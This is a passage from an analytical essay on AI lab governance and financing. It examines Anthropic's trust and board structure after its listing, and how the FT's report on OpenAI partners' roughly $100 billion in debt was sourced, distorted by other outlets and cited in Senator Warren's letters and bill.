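Investors had more formal control before the listing. Holders of preferred shares, the kind venture investors usually buy, could then elect one director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Now the founders can fill all three seats outside the trust's control. Investors put in by far their largest sum and ended up with less say over the board, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple version of the argument.

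The trust's formal power has grown. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and three later. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states that the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees also choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out.

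Critics have doubted this independence for some time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. Shortly before the S-1 filing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. But the trust agreement was not public, and loops presumed it allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

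The more immediate check comes from inside the company. When the trust picks one designated director of its four, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

This one seat matters because without it the trust and the founders have three directors each, and employees could end up deciding who holds the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing similarly and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, keeping investors off the board protects the mission only as far as the founders and staff want to protect it.

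Suppliers still have bargaining power. Google and AMD have both tied financing for Anthropic to conditions, which in AMD's case include milestones for delivering and installing its chips. Zinner notes that the existence of such rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Public shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again. That may matter soon, because the company will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors to be patient while it burns through billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

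### How capital can serve a mission

Outside money can also make a lab more independent. Google had promised Anthropic up to $20 billion if it met certain conditions. In November, Google bought $10 billion of shares, which gave Anthropic half of that money in cash with no conditions left to meet. AMD's purchase did the same for $2.5 billion. A lab with cash can refuse a bad offer, which OpenAI could not easily do in June 2025.

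At OpenAI, growth also pays for the non-profit's work. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation, though new shares will have since reduced the foundation's percentage. Few charities have ever had close to that much to spend. The drawback is that the foundation, which appoints the directors, now has a very large financial interest in the share price.

Public benefit status also helps, because it protects directors from investors' lawsuits when they put safety ahead of returns. But it doesn't require them to put safety first, and they can weigh the same interests and decide in favour of growth.

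The commercial pressure may not depend on investors having votes. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. Whichever four directors the trust elects, about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments, mostly for computing, will fall due in the year from 30 September 2026.

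## Unnamed sources and the use of the reporting in policy debates

Anthropic's voting rules and spending commitments are now in a public filing. OpenAI is still private and publishes nothing comparable, and the special-purpose vehicles behind its data centres disclose even less. A reporter who wants to know who has borrowed money because of OpenAI has to ask people who have seen the contracts, and they rarely want to be named. *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) cites sources who asked for anonymity because the deal was private.

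The November 2025 story about the debts of OpenAI's partners is a good test of this kind of reporting, and it is Kinder's. The Irish Times copy has no byline, but US Senator Elizabeth Warren credited the story to Kinder in a footnote to a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The letter's footnotes list co-authors for other articles, so Kinder probably wrote this one alone. One footnote dates an article to ten months after the letter, but a mistake in the year is more likely than a mistake in the author's name.

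### The newspaper's rules

The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) generally requires at least two sources for a story containing contentious allegations. The editor of the day must approve any exception before publication. Reporters should name their sources where appropriate, and otherwise describe them as precisely as they can without exposing them.

The rule used to be broader. The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2021) generally required reporters to have two independent sources for every story and to know a separate sourcing policy kept on the newspaper's intranet. The newer wording drops "independent", which matters because two bankers who heard the same thing in the same meeting provide little more confirmation than one. Editors may still insist on independence, but the published rule no longer requires it. It is also unclear whether news that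 banks are discussing a loan counts as a contentious allegation.

Readers can judge unnamed sources by how a reporter describes them, though they can't check how many people the reporter spoke to. Kinder quoted "a senior OpenAI executive", which indicates what the speaker was likely to know and whose side they were on. She attributed her account of talks over a $38 billion loan to "people familiar with the matter", who could be bankers, borrowers or lawyers.

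### Why a source might talk

Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires the news agency's journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to talk to all sides of a deal. Readers never learn the source's track record, but they can often get a hint of the motive from the source's position.

Negotiators want the other side to believe they can walk away, as Microsoft's did in June 2025. A lender may want to make a loan look popular. When Bloomberg Law reported on the New Mexico loan, the lead banks had brought in others and were about to sell the debt. News that about 20 banks had joined could have helped the sale, so the banks had a reason to talk to Bloomberg, though nothing shows that they were its sources.

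A person close to SoftBank told Kinder that the group had repaid $1 billion of an $8.5 billion loan for its OpenAI investment, and had used several billion dollars of other borrowing to redeem old bonds. Both details make SoftBank look less financially stretched, and an investor usually wants its finances to look sound. The details may well be true, and since SoftBank is a listed company, its accounts would probably show if either was false.

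### Documents, testimony and calculations

A source who leaks a document can choose what to leak, but can't distort its words and numbers by retelling them. George Hammond of the Financial Times reported in September 2026 on a private presentation that projected a $278 billion cash deficit from 2026 to 2030. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) uses that figure to test OpenAI's valuation. Even an authentic presentation would only establish what someone projected, and the actual deficit could be much larger or smaller.

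Testimony can describe an unsigned deal, but its reliability depends on the speaker's knowledge and honesty. Kinder's November story cites no leaked document. Its total of "almost $100 billion" combines a figure calculated by the newspaper's staff, one with no stated source and one from testimony.

| Part | Basis given | Status in November 2025 | Borrower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least $30 billion | Financial Times analysis | Borrowed | SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave |
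| About $28 billion | None stated | Borrowed | Mainly SPVs of Blue Owl and Crusoe |
| $38 billion | People familiar with the matter | In talks | SPVs that the developer Vantage was preparing |

The newspaper did not publish how it calculated the $30 billion, but three debts add up to nearly that much. Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds to pay for its OpenAI commitments, SoftBank had taken the $8.5 billion loan, and CoreWeave had a $2.6 billion loan for its OpenAI contracts. They total $29.1 billion, or $28.1 billion after SoftBank's repayment, so the analysis must have included something else.

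The $28 billion figure is well supported. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) lists two loans for the Abilene site, of $7.1 billion and $2.3 billion. With the New Mexico loan, the total is $27.4 billion.

### Whether the $38 billion loan closed

Bloomberg reported the $38 billion before Kinder did. In early September 2025, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading the package. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported that several banks had already committed to $23 billion of it for the Texas site, so "in talks" may understate how firmly part of the money was committed. Bloomberg's report offers only limited support for Kinder's, since both may have relied on the same people.

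In late October the loan was due to close that week, according to Proximo's *Oracle nears $38bn funding for US AI data centres* (2025), but five weeks later Kinder's sources still expected it to close "in the coming weeks". In December the Financial Times counted the full $38 billion in its analysis of Oracle's off-balance-sheet debt, which suggests that the loan had closed by then, but none of these accounts confirms this or gives a closing date.

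By November 2025, the partners had borrowed at least $58 billion, about 60 per cent of the total. Kinder warned that the true figure might already be much higher, because SoftBank and CoreWeave had borrowed other money without explicitly tying it to OpenAI.

The total also doesn't measure how much lenders would lose if OpenAI failed. Oracle would still owe its bondholders, and SoftBank has other assets it could use to repay its lenders, but the SPV loans are more exposed.

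The first public strain on one of these loans came in September 2026, when Oracle sent the New Mexico site's developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside a company's control. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, traces the notice to setbacks that included the state land commissioner's rejection of part of the plans. Oracle said the project was still on schedule and the notice did not cancel its lease. Investors were nervous anyway, and Oracle's bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. Kinder had correctly identified the tenant's rent as the weak point, but her story was about the risk that OpenAI couldn't pay, and the first strain came from local opposition instead.

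### "Other people's balance sheets"

The best-known line in the story comes from the senior OpenAI executive, who said using other people's balance sheets was "kind of the strategy." If the newspaper quoted the executive correctly, at least one person near the top of OpenAI saw the partners' borrowing as deliberate. The quote is useful evidence because the debt figures alone can't show intent.

The remark doesn't show that the plan was OpenAI's official policy, or that the partners were fooled. Oracle and CoreWeave borrowed because they expected to earn money from OpenAI. A critic of OpenAI would read the remark as a confession, but an executive might equally say it as a boast, since investors tend to like a company that grows on someone else's borrowing.

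Kinder wrote that OpenAI was benefiting "without taking on financial risks itself", which goes too far. OpenAI had little debt and had not drawn on its $4 billion credit line, but it had signed $1.4 trillion of deals for computing power that it couldn't yet afford. Those deals were a financial risk for OpenAI even if its partners took out the loans.

### How retelling changed the figures

The wording first shifted in the newspaper's own headline, which left out the "on course to" in Kinder's first sentence. The headline probably complies with the Financial Times' code, which bars headlines that the text does not support, because "amass" can describe something still under way. But anyone who read only the headline would think the partners already owed the money.

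Other outlets went further. Edwards's headline described the partners as "carrying" the whole sum, although he listed the last $38 billion as "on the table in further talks". Keegan, in *OpenAI’s partners shouldering $100 billion of debt, taking on all the risk*, changed "almost" to "at least". The Decoder's *AI infrastructure expansion drives massive debt across major tech partners* also treated the $96 billion as already borrowed, and apparently credited the Financial Times with a comparison of CoreWeave's obligations and revenue that Edwards had added from the company's results. PYMNTS's short summary, *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt*, got this right by describing the borrowing as still to come.

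EnterpriseAM's *How off-balance-sheet financing is masking the true cost of the AI boom* made a different error in citing the December analysis of SPVs. It said Oracle accounted for "just about two-thirds" of the $120 billion, which would be $80 billion. Oracle's share was $66 billion, or 55 per cent, and rises only to about 61 per cent if the total excludes equity. Someone may have read $66 billion as 66 per cent.

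These mistakes mostly make the debt look larger or more certain. A reader who sees the same number in four outlets may think each one confirmed it, when all four relied on one newspaper.

### Senator Warren's letters

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was worried about OpenAI's finances before Kinder's story appeared. On 18 November 2025, ten days before the story, she wrote to two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to ask whether the government planned to prop up AI companies. In the letter, she complained of "tens of billions of dollars of debt" behind OpenAI's investments (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested on 5 November that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. Sam Altman had denied the next day that OpenAI wanted guarantees for its data centres.

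Kinder's story gave Warren a figure and a quotation for an argument she was already making. In her letter to Altman of 28 January 2026, Warren wrote that OpenAI had "successfully" leveraged other people's balance sheets and had benefited from almost $100 billion "borrowed to build data centers for the company". The executive quoted in the story had described this only as a strategy. The total also included $38 billion that was still under negotiation when Kinder wrote, and money that SoftBank had borrowed to invest in OpenAI. Warren cited the story again when she wrote that the arrangement left CoreWeave and Oracle less financially stable, but Kinder did not make that judgement.

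Two of the letter's 55 footnotes cite Kinder's story. Warren's main estimate, a gap of up to $300 billion between OpenAI's commitments and its revenue, doesn't depend on the story. Her staff subtracted OpenAI's projected revenue from 2028 to 2033, $1.1 trillion, from its $1.4 trillion in commitments. They left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027, which the letter mentions. Including it would cut the gap to $210 billion, though OpenAI couldn't spend all its revenue on computing. Warren asked Altman for the terms of each partnership and about any talks on loan guarantees, but not what the partners owed.

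### From the letters to a bill

A different letter did more to shape the proposed legislation. On 22 January 2026, Warren and three other Democratic senators wrote to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators. They asked for a formal investigation of AI debt, in which the Treasury's Office of Financial Research would compel banks, insurers and private credit funds to hand over data. The letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), discusses SPVs at some length, using Meta's Hyperion deal as its example. This discussion relies on reports by National Public Radio and the Center for Public Enterprise, not the Financial Times.

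Warren cited the Bessent letter again on 8 June, when she asked the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, for another hearing on AI policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Three days later she and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require the data collection that the Treasury had not agreed to. The bill would also require FSOC to publish a report on how an AI shock could spread through the financial system and recommend ways to reduce the danger (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026).

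The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants stronger measures to keep pension funds out of speculative data-centre securities. Its *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes safeguards that could include making the funds sell any such securities they already hold.

| Document | Names Kinder | Other Financial Times journalists cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
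| Warren to Sacks and Kratsios, November 2025 | No | George Hammond, Michael Acton |
| Four senators to Bessent, January 2026 | No | Bryce Elder, John Thornhill |
| Warren to Altman, January 2026 | Yes | George Hammond, Cristina Criddle |
| Warren to Scott, June 2026 | No | None |
| Press release for the bill, June 2026 | No | None |
| AI Now's recommendation | No | None |

The press release presents the bill as a follow-up to the Bessent letter, and that letter is the only source AI Now cites for its recommendation. Neither document shows any influence from Kinder's work. Senate staff may have read her stories without citing them, but there is no evidence of that here. The senators and AI Now are also not fully independent of each other, since in November Warren cited an opinion article by Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead AI Now.

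Researchers rarely, if ever, cite Kinder. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that mentions her. This is weak evidence, because the search can miss reference lists and doesn't cover the online forums where people also debate AI governance. Peterson does use the Financial Times' reporting on AI companies' finances, but through Hammond's stories.

All of this debate is about who loses money if the AI boom ends badly, and whether taxpayers will have to cover the losses. Warren did ask Altman what would happen if his models stopped improving, but only because revenue might then fall short. Her June letter to Scott raised AI-enabled cyberattacks separately from the borrowing. Under the bill, regulators would learn which banks and funds are exposed to OpenAI, but not whether its models are safe to release.
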